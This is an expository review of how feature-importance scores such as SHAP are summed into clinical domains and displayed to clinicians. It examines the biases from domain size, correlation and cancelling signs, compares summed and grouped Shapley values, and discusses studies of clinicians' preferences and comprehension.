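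Many features could reasonably go under more than one domain. An intensive-care doctor would class all three breathing measures in a typical chart (rate, volume and pressure) as ventilation, but respiratory rate is also a vital sign. The weaning study counts glucose as physiology, although many doctors would look for it among the laboratory results. A do-not-resuscitate order, the sixth-ranked feature in that study's model, does not clearly fit any of the five domains.

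*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) describes two ways to group features when explaining a prediction. One groups features with a similar practical meaning, as clinical domains do. The other groups features that are statistically related, which could place urine output, a fluid measurement, with creatinine, a blood test of kidney function. Jullum and colleagues note that there is no gold standard and that it may be informative to explain the same prediction with several groupings. This would be an easy way to test a clinical display. If moving glucose or APACHE II to another domain changes which domain comes first, the ranking depends too much on the grouping to be shown to a physician without a warning.

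### Large domains and small ones

Adding up scores favours domains with many features. The number of features often depends more on how the developer prepared the data than on how much a hospital measures. In the cardiology admission model, for example, one blood test, NT-proBNP, supplies at least three features: its maximum, its recent values and a flag for results above 1,000.

Blattmann, Katalinic and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Post-Valve-Replacement EHR Cohort for Comparative AI Studies*, show how much the number of features in a category can matter. They assembled the records of 3,890 patients who had a heart valve replaced at a Boston hospital. The dataset has 6,313 features in six categories, ranging from 5 demographic features to 3,901 diagnoses. The task was to predict whether a patient would return to intensive care during the same hospital stay, as 11.5% did.

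For each category, Blattmann and colleagues report three numbers. The mean importance is the average score of the category's features, rescaled so that the six categories add up to 1. The cumulated importance is the category's share of the sum of all scores. The size-normalised importance compares that share with the category's share of the features, so a value above 1 means the category contributes more than expected for its size. The table gives these numbers for φk, a correlation coefficient that measures how strongly each feature is associated with readmission, without using a prediction model.

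| Category | Features | Mean | Cumulated | Size-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 3,901 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Procedures | 1,650 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| Medications | 652 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.34 |
| Laboratory | 72 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 17.19 |
| Monitoring | 33 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 3.50 |
| Demographics | 5 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 1.01 |

Procedures have the largest cumulated importance, followed by diagnoses and then laboratory results. Diagnoses rank second even though a typical diagnosis is less important than a typical feature of any other category except monitoring. Laboratory results rank first by a wide margin on both of the other measures. Blattmann and colleagues write that laboratory features have the largest cumulated share under all the methods they tried, but this is not true of φk in their own table. They do warn that redundant features can inflate a category's φk total.

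They also scored the features of two prediction models. They used SHAP for a boosted-tree model, and laboratory results ranked highest on all three measures, with a mean of 0.69, a cumulated importance of 0.74 and a size-normalised importance of 64.60. The other model was a transformer, a type of neural network, which read each patient's record in chronological order. They scored its features with integrated gradients, which tracks how the output changes as the input moves from a neutral starting point to the patient's actual record. For this model, demographics had the highest mean importance (0.52, against 0.28 for laboratory results) but a cumulated importance of only 0.01, against 0.50 for laboratory results. A chart could therefore accurately show demographics, including age, as either the most important category or one of the least, depending on the measure.

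"Per feature" appears to mean two different things in the φk table. Monitoring has the lowest mean importance but the second-highest size-normalised importance. Both measures are meant to correct for category size, so they should rank the categories in the same order if they use the same counts. Blattmann and colleagues divided each continuous measurement into ranges, such as normal and fast heart rates, and the boosted-tree model counts how often each range occurs, so one laboratory test becomes several inputs. The mean appears to use the number of inputs, and the size-normalised figure the number of original measurements. This is an inference from the published numbers.

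Dividing a domain's score by its number of features is a poor correction for size, because it penalises domains that contain useless features. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this with simulated data in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*. One group had six features, two of which affected the outcome. The other had two features, one of which affected the outcome as strongly as each of those two. The first group scored about twice as high as the second, as it should. Dividing by the number of features would reverse the order, since 2 ÷ 6 is less than 1 ÷ 2. Similarly, adding a hundred irrelevant blood tests to hospital data would make the laboratory domain look less important, even if the model used none of them.

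An average can still be the right choice for some purposes, such as deciding whether a group of features is worth its size. *GRASP* (2026), a method for choosing which features a model should keep, scores each group by the mean of its members' scores and penalises low-scoring groups more heavily. But a physician who wants to know how much a model relies on laboratory results needs the total, preferably with the number of features printed next to it.

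Two domains of the same size can also get different scores when they matter equally. In another simulation, Au and colleagues created three groups of ten features, with each group having the same influence on the outcome. The features were closely correlated in the first group, moderately in the second and weakly in the third. In a random forest trained on the data, the third group scored on average less than half as high as the first on measures based on shuffling. The first split in each tree used features from the first group more often, even features that had no influence on the outcome. The scores may have described the forest correctly, but they were a poor guide to how much each group mattered in the data. Clinical domains probably also differ in how closely their features are correlated. A patient's airway pressures in successive weeks tend to be similar, while a platelet count and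 a liver test are less closely related.

### Scoring a domain as one unit

A developer can score a whole domain at once instead of adding up the scores of its features. For permutation importance, this means shuffling all the domain's features together, so that each patient receives another patient's complete set of ventilator readings. Au and colleagues point out that this preserves the relationships among those features. It also measures importance that similar features share, which adding up can miss. If two airway pressures carry nearly the same information, shuffling either one alone may reduce accuracy only slightly because the model can still use the other. Shuffling both removes the information, and the loss of accuracy shows how much the model relied on it.

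Shapley values can also be calculated for a whole clinical domain. A summed Shapley value adds up the values of the domain's separate features. A grouped Shapley value uses the same formula as for single features, but treats each domain as one player. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses grouped Shapley values for medical data with very many variables, where a patient's entire gene-expression profile can count as one feature.

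The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises by 12 percentage points only when two ventilation features and one laboratory feature are all abnormal, as they are in this patient. Assume also that the model treats an unknown feature as normal. Whichever of the three features becomes known last then adds the full 12 points, and the other two add nothing. Each feature comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 4 points. Adding these values up by domain gives 8 points to ventilation and 4 to laboratory results. If the domains are the players instead, there are only two possible orders, and each domain comes last in one of them, so each gets 6 points.

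Both answers add up to 12, so both account for the whole prediction. They differ in how they divide the effect of the combination. Au and colleagues prove that Shapley's rule splits each interaction equally among the players that take part in it. If an interaction involves m features from d domains, and k of the features belong to one domain, then:

- the summed value gives that domain k ÷ m of the effect
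- the grouped value gives it 1 ÷ d.

In the example, these fractions are 2/3 and 1/2. If the model required five abnormal ventilation features instead of two, the summed values would be 10 and 2, while the grouped values would remain 6 and 6. Summed values are therefore also biased towards large domains, at least for interactions.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree when the model is a sum of separate parts, each using features from only one domain, and the features in different domains are statistically independent. A domain's value is then its part of the prediction for this patient minus the average of that part over all patients. Clinical models will rarely meet either condition. A tree that splits on airway pressure and then on albumin violates the first, and the second fails because very sick patients tend to have abnormal results in several domains at once.

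The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Given the fractions above, the methods also agree if every interaction involves the same number of features from each domain it includes. For example, if an interaction involves one ventilation feature and one laboratory feature, both methods assign half of its effect to each domain.

Jullum and colleagues simulated models with 10 features in three or five groups to see how much summed and grouped values can differ. In a linear model without interactions, the gap widened as the correlation between features rose. When features are correlated, knowing one reveals something about the others, so credit can pass between domains. The gap was generally larger with three groups than with five. It stayed small when features were closely correlated within groups but only weakly between them, which is a reason to define domains so that related features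 are grouped together.

Jullum and colleagues found a large gap in a model with curved interactions between pairs of features from different groups, even when all the features were independent. This is puzzling because each interaction involves one feature from each of two groups, so the gap should be zero by the rule that Au and colleagues proved. Sampling error may be part of the explanation, since Jullum and colleagues estimated the expected predictions from 1,000 random draws.

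Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed values. Grouped values are true Shapley values for the domains, and they are much faster to compute directly from the Shapley formula. Grouping 50 features into five domains reduces the number of terms by a factor of more than 10 trillion. This speed matters less for boosted trees because they have a fast SHAP method.

Summed values also have two advantages in a clinical display. First, a domain's score equals the sum of the scores inside it. If ventilation were instead scored as a single player, a physician would see 6 points for the domain but 4 for each of its two features, and might reasonably suspect a mistake. Second, summed values for one domain do not depend on how the developer divides up the rest. Suppose the developer splits ventilation into two domains, pressures and oxygen, with one of the abnormal features in each. When each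 domain is scored as a player, there are now three players with 4 points each, so the two ventilation domains total 8 points where the single domain had 6, even though the model and the patient are the same. With summed values, the total for ventilation is 8 in both cases.

Grouped values suit a display whose domains are fixed and whose users will never look at the features inside them, while summed values are better for a display that lets physicians move from a domain to its features. Naming the method in the paper or software matters most, because a reader cannot tell the two apart from the chart.

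Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* that a group's score should not be just the sum of its members' scores. Their example is a system that fails only when two components both have a fault. A clinical equivalent would be an alarm that sounds only when two readings are both abnormal. When both are normal, either reading guarantees that the alarm stays silent. On their scale, where 1 is a full explanation, each reading scores 1 and so does the pair. Adding the two scores would give 2, more than a full explanation.

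The score measures how much more predictable the output becomes when a group's values are fixed. When the alarm sounds, the rarer abnormality scores higher. If one reading is abnormal 10% of the time and the other 80% of the time, they score 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. This matches how a doctor might explain the alarm, by pointing to the unusual finding. But the scores of different groups do not generally add up to a meaningful total, so they could not be used in a chart that divides one total among the domains.

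### Contributions that cancel

SHAP values can be positive or negative, so the features in a domain can work against each other. Suppose that a patient's high airway pressure raises the predicted risk by 5 percentage points and the respiratory rate lowers it by 5. In the laboratory domain, albumin raises the risk by 3 points and haemoglobin by 1. The domain scores depend on whether the software drops the minus signs before or after it adds up the features:

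| Order of steps | Ventilation | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the features, then drop the sign | 0 | 4 |
| Drop the signs, then add up the features | 10 | 4 |

This patient's ventilation scores, +5 and −5, add up to 0 if their signs are kept and to 10, the largest total of any domain, if the signs are ignored. The 0 is the correct net effect, but it hides two strong signals, and the prediction could change quickly if one of them disappeared. The 10 shows that the model makes heavy use of ventilation readings, but a physician could easily take it to mean that the patient's breathing has raised the risk. For a single patient, it would be safer to show the +5 and the −5 separately.

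A global chart has to drop the signs at some point. Dropping them before adding up the features in a domain never gives a smaller total than dropping them afterwards, and the two totals are equal only if the features never pull in opposite directions. *GRASP* drops the signs first, taking the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature before combining the features into groups. Nothing can cancel out in the Taichung totals, because gain has no direction. Like the second row of the table, they reflect how much the trees use a domain, but not whether it raises or lowers anyone's risk.

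Published descriptions do not always make clear whether absolute values were taken before or after summing the SHAP values in each category. *A machine learning model for automated anesthesia risk classification* groups the SHAP values of a model that assigns patients with a narrowed lower spine to anaesthetic risk classes. Baseline characteristics and lifestyle habits rank first with 30.6%, followed by the cardiovascular system with 30.3%. The paper defines a category's contribution as its mean absolute SHAP value across all patients, as a percentage of the total, which fits either order. The gap is only 0.3 percentage points, so the other order could easily put the cardiovascular system first.

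The top two categories account for more than 60% of the sum of the absolute SHAP values. The paper describes this as more than 60% of the model's predictions, but the figure doesn't show that these categories determine 60% of the classifications, or that the model would lose 60% of its accuracy without them.

The same problem affects the sum of 0.53 for breathing in the mortality model of Karim and colleagues, which adds the scores of two respiratory features (0.35 and 0.18) without their signs. The average net effect of the two features is 0.53 if they push the prediction in the same direction in every patient, but it could be as low as 0.17, well below the 0.27 for age, if they always push in opposite directions. The two rates probably agree in most patients, since someone who arrives breathing fast often continues to. But we cannot tell from the published scores whether breathing or age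 has the larger net effect on a typical prediction. To find out, the developer would have to add the two respiratory values for each patient before dropping the sign.

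## Ways of showing the totals to a clinician

Charts of feature importance can add up the scores within a clinical domain, in order of importance, in steps from the average risk to one patient's risk, or over the hours of a hospital stay. The same scores can look very different in each type of chart.

In this invented example, a model puts an intensive care patient's risk of death at 24%, compared with an average prediction of 10%. The model uses five measurements, averaged within each of three eight-hour periods, which makes 15 features. The table gives their SHAP values in percentage points.

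| Measurement (domain) | Hours 1–8 | Hours 9–16 | Hours 17–24 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airway pressure (ventilation) | +1 | +2 | +5 | +8 |
| Inspired oxygen (ventilation) | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 |
| Lactate (laboratory) | +6 | +2 | −2 | +6 |
| Blood pH (laboratory) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Urine output (fluids) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Total | +8 | +4 | +2 | +14 |

### Bars for clinical domains

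The simplest display has one bar per domain, so a physician can compare their lengths. This patient's bars would be +9 for laboratory results, +3 for fluids and +2 for ventilation, which add up to the 14 points between 10% and 24%. The chart doesn't show the scores of individual measurements within each domain. Her airway pressure has the highest score of the five measurements, but her low need for oxygen offsets most of it, so ventilation looks unimportant.

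A developer can avoid this by drawing a bar for every feature and colouring each bar by domain. Both ventilation scores are then visible, but the physician has to add up the bars of each colour by eye. This is feasible with five measurements but not practical with the 300 features of the Taichung weaning model.

Another option is to group the features before training the model, so their contributions don't have to be added up afterwards. *xMICD* (2026) compares ways of entering diagnoses into a boosted-tree model that predicts deaths in intensive care. With one feature per diagnosis code, the SHAP chart lists respiratory failure, cardiac arrest and acute kidney failure separately, and the paper calls such explanations highly fragmented. Sorting the codes into clinical groups first gave a more structured chart. However, grouping removes the distinctions between diagnoses within a group, so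 a physician cannot see which one raised the risk.

### Running totals over ranked features

A second type of chart ranks the features and plots a running total of their importance scores. *Feature Identification Using Interpretability Machine Learning Predicting Risk Factors for Disease Severity* (Datta, Ray and colleagues, 2024) used one for 5,371 patients in hospital with COVID-19 in South Florida. Three random forests were trained on the same 24 features to predict mechanical ventilation, admission to intensive care and admission to intermediate care. The curve reached 90% of the total after 13 features for ventilation, 12 for intensive care and 13 for intermediate care. It would have taken 22 if all 24 features had mattered equally, so importance was only moderately concentrated.

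This curve shows how much a shortlist leaves out, which a chart of the top 25 or 30 features does not. The curve does not show the direction of each effect or anything about individual patients.

Like the 60% reported for the anaesthesia model, this 90% is a share of the summed scores, not of the model's accuracy. The intermediate-care model had an AUC of 0.64 and the intensive-care model had one of 0.80, yet their curves reach 90% at almost the same point.

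Datta and colleagues then counted how many of the leading features came from each category. For ventilation, they found six illnesses the patients already had, five sociodemographic characteristics and two medications. A count gives the thirteenth feature the same weight as the first, and it depends on how features are assigned to categories. Body mass index is counted among the six illnesses, but the paper's description of the data lists it as a sociodemographic characteristic. Counting it there would put sociodemographic characteristics ahead of illnesses, six to five.

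Many displays show only the top of the ranked list. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) uses one list for factors that raise a patient's risk and another for factors that lower it. Each list keeps the factors that score at least 20% of that list's highest score. If the strongest factor raising the risk scores 10 and the strongest factor lowering it scores 1, the cut-offs are 2 and 0.2. The display would then omit a factor that raises the risk by 1.5 but include one that lowers it by 0.3. A doctor comparing the two lists would see a more balanced case than the model's full set of scores shows.

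### From the average risk to one patient's risk

Waterfall, force and decision plots all start at the average prediction and move to the patient's own, one feature at a time.

A waterfall plot gives each step its own row. For the invented patient, airway pressure raises the risk from 10% to 18%, inspired oxygen lowers it to 12%, lactate raises it to 18%, blood pH to 21% and urine output to 24%. The plot shows the sign of every score and that the scores add up. With one row per measurement, it doesn't show timing, so lactate appears as a single step of +6 although the latest lactate readings lower her risk. The intermediate totals are also easy to misread. The first 18% is only the running total after the first step, and it would change if the steps were drawn in another order. It is not the model's prediction for someone with this airway pressure and otherwise average readings.

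Datta and colleagues also use the name "waterfall plot" for their ranked curve for all patients, so a reader should check whether a chart with that name starts from an average risk or from zero.

A force plot puts the same steps on a single line. *CINPred*, a paper on a tool for predicting precancerous changes of the cervix, describes the scores as arrows that push the prediction up or down from the baseline. For the invented patient, arrows totaling 20 points would push up and arrows totaling 6 points would push down. The plot takes little space and makes the balance between the two sides obvious, but small contributions are too narrow to label. Chan and colleagues drew force plots for two of their Taichung patients.

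In a decision plot, each patient is a line that starts at the model's average prediction and shifts sideways at each feature until it reaches the prediction for that patient. Many patients fit on one chart, so a reader can see where their paths separate, but individual scores become harder to read as lines are added. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable CT-based machine learning model integrating carotid plaque*, plotted 20 patients from a model that identifies which deposits in the neck arteries have caused symptoms such as a stroke. The model had classified all 20 correctly, ten with symptoms and ten without. In testing, it misclassified almost one patient in five, and including some of those patients in the plot could have shown which features led to the errors.

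### Scores over time

Intensive-care data change by the hour, so some displays add up the scores over time or lay them out over time. Adding up each column of the invented patient's table gives +8 for the first eight hours, +4 for the next eight and +2 for the last. All three totals are contributions to one prediction, made at the end of the day, and they do not show how her risk changed during it. A physician glancing at them as three bars might still conclude that she is recovering. The most worrying number in the table, the +5 for her latest airway pressure, is also not visible in the +2 total.

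A heatmap avoids this by showing the whole table, with a coloured cell for each measurement and period. Readers can still see the rise in airway pressure and the fall in lactate, but they can't work out the totals from the colours.

Other displays explain a series of predictions. *Interpretable recurrent neural network models for dynamic prediction of the extubation failure* includes a chart of one patient's risk of failing without the breathing tube. Red bars above each prediction mark the top three features pushing towards failure, and blue bars below mark features pushing towards success. The chart shows how the risk changes over time, but it omits every feature outside the top few. It also identifies features by number, so the reader has to look each one up in a table at the side. The bars at each time point belong to a separate prediction, so adding them up across the day would not explain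 any of the predictions.

Summing over too many things can make a score uninterpretable. *Prediction of Acid-Base and Potassium Imbalances in Intensive Care Patients* (Phetrittikun, Suvirat and colleagues, 2023) predicted nine outcomes from 87 variables, sampled every 15 minutes for 12 hours. That is 4,176 values per prediction, so some summing was unavoidable. To show one patient over 30 hours, the paper summed the SHAP values over the time steps and then over the outcomes. But the outcomes include both high and low potassium. A low potassium reading should raise the predicted risk of low potassium and lower the predicted risk of high potassium. If the signs are kept, these contributions can cancel out, and potassium can appear unimportant when a doctor would most want to see it.

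A sum over time also gives more weight to measurements that staff take often, just as a domain total gives more weight to domains with many features. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* instead averages the size of the SHAP values over the times when staff took a measurement, to make variables measured on different schedules comparable.

Time displays can also cover many patients. *A long short-term memory network with SHAP interpretability for dynamic prediction* tracks a model of delirium in intensive care over seven periods. Invasive ventilation had its highest mean absolute SHAP value, 0.286, in the third period, and blood pH had the highest value of any feature in the fifth, 0.252. A single total for the whole stay would not show this change.

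### What clinicians chose when researchers asked them

Several groups have involved clinicians in designing these displays. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (2020) describes five prototypes that researchers showed to 21 nurses and physicians from a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. The participants met in three focus groups of about 90 minutes each, then filled in a questionnaire on the design options. The prototypes explained the study's mortality model, a random forest with 146 features. Some showed individual features, while others combined all the features from one laboratory test or vital sign. They gave the risk as either a probability or odds, and used either a force plot or a tornado plot, in which ranked bars extend left and right from a centre line.

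All the participants preferred displays that were easier to read, with risk shown as a percentage and related features combined. Nurses tended to want a simple, fixed display organised by type of assessment, such as laboratory tests, while physicians wanted one they could explore. Participants also asked for the average risk to be shown more prominently, since a risk of 40% is more alarming when the average is 2%.

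The final design had one bar per test or vital sign. Pointing at a bar showed its individual features, and selecting it also showed the raw values and a graph of them over time. The researchers chose the tornado plot because some participants found the force plot confusing, although preferences were mixed. This is weak evidence against force plots, because the only prototype with a force plot was also the only one without interactive controls. The paper does not report a test of the final design.

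Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, held separate sessions with four physicians and four intensive-care nurses at a German university hospital. Their system is meant to recommend ventilator settings rather than predict a risk, and the mock-ups used invented data and had no working model. Each group saw three versions of a feature-importance display: bars for the top seven features, bars for all features, and a heatmap of the top seven over successive recommendations. Both groups chose the bars for the top seven features. The physicians thought the heatmap would be useful for research but not for daily work.

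Both groups could also identify the measurement with an importance of 80%. But they answered collectively, so one well-informed member could have answered for everyone, and finding the bar marked 80% does not require knowing what the percentage means. One physician wrote, "Importance is not clear. Which consequences should be drawn?" The physicians suggested removing the numbers from the axis, because the differences between features mattered more to them than the exact values. Removing them would prevent anyone from reading a score of 0.53 as 53% of the risk. But it would also remove the scale, so a patient whose features moved the prediction by one point could look the same as one whose features moved it by 40. For a risk model, labelling the axis in percentage points of risk seems better. Jung and colleagues plan to compare an empty axis with other versions.

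A larger comparison, published in 2026, favoured a heatmap. Researchers trained a random forest to predict whether an intensive-care patient would need a breathing tube within the next hour, using ten measurements from the previous six hours. They adapted three SHAP displays to show change over time: a force plot, a bar chart and a heatmap. The heatmap was "dual-encoded", meaning it showed both the patient's readings and their contributions to the prediction. The researchers surveyed 206 clinicians online, using seven comprehension questions and a set of ratings.

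| Display | Clinicians who preferred it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | about 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

Clinicians also rated the heatmap highest for usefulness and ease of use, yet they made the most mistakes with it. The researchers think it was popular because it showed readings and contributions together, so clinicians did not have to combine them mentally. This is plausible, and the mistakes may reflect harder questions, since a display with more information allows them. Practice might also close the gap in accuracy, since the clinicians saw each display only briefly. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a display by popularity. The scores need some caution, because the reported average over all formats was 78%, lower than these three figures would suggest.

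The German clinicians' rejection of a heatmap does not really contradict this result, because their heatmap showed only importance, without the patient's readings. The alternative was also a short bar chart of the current recommendation, whereas all three displays in the intubation survey covered several hours. The two studies suggest that clinicians will accept a dense chart that includes readings they would otherwise have to look up, but not one that only adds more scores.

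### Slopes, standard deviations and other unfamiliar features

Even a well-designed chart fails if the reader does not know what the features are. Many are engineered features, which a developer calculates from a series of readings, such as the slope or standard deviation of a patient's heart rate. Developers need them because many models accept only a fixed number of inputs per patient. In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) predicted complications after heart surgery in 1,826 children, whose records held 754,213 vital-sign readings from the operating theatre, or about 413 per child. Their software condensed each series into a few numbers, including its mean, standard deviation and trend.

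Doctors know what a heart rate of 150 means but have never learned a normal range for the standard deviation of heart rate. These features also leave out the direction or level of the heart rate, which a doctor would look for first. The standard deviation is the same for a steady climb from 80 to 120 as for a steady fall from 120 to 80. A slope gives the direction but not the starting level, and a rise of two beats per hour may be welcome in a patient who starts at 45 and worrying in one who starts at 130.

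Leaving such features out could make a model less accurate. In *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs*, the slope of a patient's sodium level and the variability of the respiratory rate were among the most influential features. The problem is worse in models built on scans. In Wang and colleagues' model, the top-ranked feature appears under its software name, "original_shape_LeastAxisLength".

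Plain wording helps a little. The paediatric prototypes included a feature called "Cr change from min > 0.35", meaning that creatinine had risen by more than 0.35 from its lowest value. Participants asked for simpler terms, and the final wording is that creatinine has increased since its minimum value. They also wanted to see the lowest value, the current value and the exact increase.

Grouping features lets a doctor start from the measurement and ignore the statistics. Cheng and colleagues worked with six clinicians from a children's hospital in China, all of whom found it hard to explore hundreds of features and agreed with grouping them. Their list puts the mean, standard deviation and trend of the pulse under "pulse", and separates features recorded before surgery from those recorded during it. A group's score is the sum of its features' SHAP values. In one session, a doctor saw that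 the features from surgery had a much longer bar than the earlier ones, so he opened that group and examined oxygen saturation and lactate. Nearly all of their contribution came from the means, so he didn't have to interpret a standard deviation. He then opened the original readings and saw that lactate had started to rise in the early afternoon.

All six clinicians wanted this link to the original records, and one estimated that finding the relevant entries by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. Later designs offer similar links. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), the interface lists features by category in order of importance, and selecting a feature plots its history over the patient's risk curve. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends placing each feature's value beside its score so a doctor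 can start from either.

The six clinicians also asked for normal ranges, as did some of those interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. Textbooks don't list normal ranges for slopes as they do for blood tests, so Cheng and colleagues calculated them from similar patients without complications, using the 95% confidence interval of the group's mean. Taken literally, this range is far too narrow, because a confidence interval for a mean shrinks as the group grows. In one of their examples, which had 550 infants without complications, it would extend only 0.08 standard deviations either side of the mean. If the values followed a normal distribution, more than nine in ten of those infants would fall outside it. An interval containing the middle 95% of the infants would be closer to the ranges doctors know from laboratory reports.

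As with domains, scores within a measurement can cancel out. When a heart rate is high but falling, for example, the total may be near zero, and a doctor would then have little reason to open the group. A small mark on groups that contain opposing scores would solve this and take up almost no space.

Showing details on request also helps only if clinicians ask for them. Jung and colleagues put the system's certainty and a warning about unusual input values beside each recommendation, and feature importance on a second screen. The physicians found the second screen useful, but the nurses doubted that they would use it in daily practice. Jung and colleagues conclude that information a nurse may need should not appear only on the second screen.

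## Whether clinicians find the displays intuitive

Clinicians usually say that they like and understand feature-importance displays. Researchers have seldom tested whether they do understand them, and the few results suggest that people can pick out the most important feature on a chart without knowing what its number means.

None of the studies discussed here, including those from Taichung, reports showing physicians the domain totals and asking what they mean. That would be the most direct way to find out whether a cumulative display is intuitive. Researchers who did consult clinicians showed them single features, or features combined by measurement.

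The closest evidence is about what clinicians prefer. Those in the Pittsburgh focus groups and in the Chinese heart-surgery project wanted related features combined. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 interview or focus-group studies of hospital staff, seven of which used SHAP. It concludes that staff had difficulty interpreting SHAP plots and that combining similar features helped. The Pittsburgh study is one of the 16, so the review partly counts the same opinions again. Combining features from one measurement leaves doctors with a familiar quantity, such as heart rate, but they may find a sum over airway pressure, oxygen concentration and other ventilator readings harder to interpret because they don't use such a quantity.

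### Fifteen interviews in Germany

Twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist took part in the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. The researchers were developing an early-warning system to alert cardiologists when a heart-failure patient at home is about to deteriorate. Their prototype used a random forest to estimate this risk from seven blood measurements, including haemoglobin, creatinine, sodium and NT-proBNP, the marker of heart strain. All 15 participants saw the same patient and the same prediction, with three explanations:

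- a SHAP bar chart of how much each measurement raised or lowered the risk
- a table of counterfactuals, which are small changes to the measurements that would change the prediction
- an Anchors rule, which states conditions under which the model makes this prediction (here, conditions on two of the measurements).

The interviewers varied the order of the displays and briefly explained how to read each one. They then asked open questions about matters such as comprehension, completeness, usefulness and trust. The table shows how many participants ranked each explanation first and how many made at least one comment of each kind.

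| | SHAP | Counterfactuals | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked it first | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Said it helped them understand the prediction | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Were unclear about what it meant | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Said it agreed with their own clinical judgement | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Said it told them something about accuracy | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Participants clearly preferred SHAP. They liked its bars and colours, which gave them a quick overview. One was pleased to see NT-proBNP at the top, where they would have put it themselves.

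Nearly half of the participants were unclear at some point about what the SHAP values meant. Several stumbled over the axis labels and units, and one cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." According to the researchers, a brief explanation resolved the confusion, and most participants then described the chart as intuitive. A hospital could easily provide the same explanation, so the initial confusion is not a serious objection to using the chart. But the interviewers did not test whether participants understood the values after the explanation. The researchers note that few participants asked in detail about SHAP values and suggest that clinicians may not need much technical instruction. Participants may also have asked little because they wrongly thought they understood.

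The answers about accuracy give some reason to suspect this. Nine participants said that they could learn something from the SHAP chart about how accurate or reliable the prediction was. SHAP values add up to the prediction whether it is right or wrong, so the chart contains no direct information about accuracy. Some of the nine may have meant only that a sensible-looking explanation makes a prediction easier to believe. That is a reasonable way to use the chart if explanations of bad predictions tend to look odd. The interviews could not show whether they do, because two senior cardiologists had already checked that the case and its explanations were clinically plausible, so no participant saw a chart that exposed a fault in the model. One of the two interviewers had helped to develop the prototype, which may have discouraged criticism.

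The other two explanations caused different problems. Six participants mistook the three scenarios in the counterfactual table for one patient's readings over time. One cardiologist thought the table showed which treatments to pursue. Another warned that it might wrongly prompt someone to give a transfusion just to raise the haemoglobin. He or she also pointed out that one suggested value, a sodium level of 155, "would be incompatible with life". The Anchors rule was quick to read, but ten participants thought a rule based on two measurements was too simple. Four objected that it covered any risk from 67% to 100%, a range one of them considered too broad for deciding which patient to see first.

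Participants wanted the SHAP chart to include normal ranges and trends. One cardiologist said that for several measurements the trend matters more than any single value. Another said that a risk of 83% meant little unless they knew how far it had risen. These requests are harder to meet with domain totals, because a sum of SHAP values over several measurements has no normal range and can stay the same while those measurements get better or worse. A domain display would therefore have to show the patient's readings as well as the totals.

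Eight of the 15 wanted more than one kind of explanation, typically the SHAP chart first and the counterfactuals on request. The researchers recommend this arrangement. They also summarise two similar studies, with ten and eleven clinicians, in which SHAP was again the favourite. The team that interviewed the eleven clinicians warned that SHAP can create a false sense of understanding and reinforce what a clinician already believes.

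### Ratings from small groups

Several groups have asked clinicians to rate explanations. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, showed ten cardiologists and internists three patient cases from a heart-disease model. The clinicians rated each type of explanation from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful). Global SHAP plots averaged 4.5, counterfactual statements 4.2 and LIME 3.1.

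The gap between SHAP and LIME is probably too large to be chance, even with ten raters. But the SHAP plot described the model as a whole, while the LIME plot explained the prediction for one patient. The clinicians also saw SHAP waterfall plots for individual patients, which would have been a fairer comparison, but Hossain and colleagues give no rating for those. The scores may therefore reflect a preference for simple global charts more than for SHAP. They also measure usefulness rather than comprehension.

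In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) asked five clinicians from one institution to rate SHAP explanations of a model that identifies which patients' diabetes is in remission after weight-loss surgery. The clinicians rated the explanations on seven questions, again out of 5. The highest average, 4.60, was for how well the leading features fitted clinical experience. The lowest were for how easy the plots were to interpret, with 3.80 for the waterfall plot and 3.60 for the summary plot, which shows each patient as a dot. Two of the five said the summary plot needed more explanation. An endocrinologist warned that clinicians without training in data science might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect.

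These five clinicians were more confident that the features were sensible than that they could read the plots. With so few raters, though, one person changing one answer by a point moves a question's average by 0.2, so the questions could easily have ranked differently with another five clinicians.

Their approval of the features is also weak evidence that the model is sound. One input is the patient's current HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Any doctor would expect it to matter, because a value below 6.5% is part of the definition of remission. Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but their discussion of one patient's waterfall plot shows how easy it is to find a medical reason for almost any attribution. In that plot, an HbA1c of 5.5% lowered the estimated chance of remission. They put this down to persistently high blood sugar, but 5.5% is a normal value, so the model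 may have learned something wrong.

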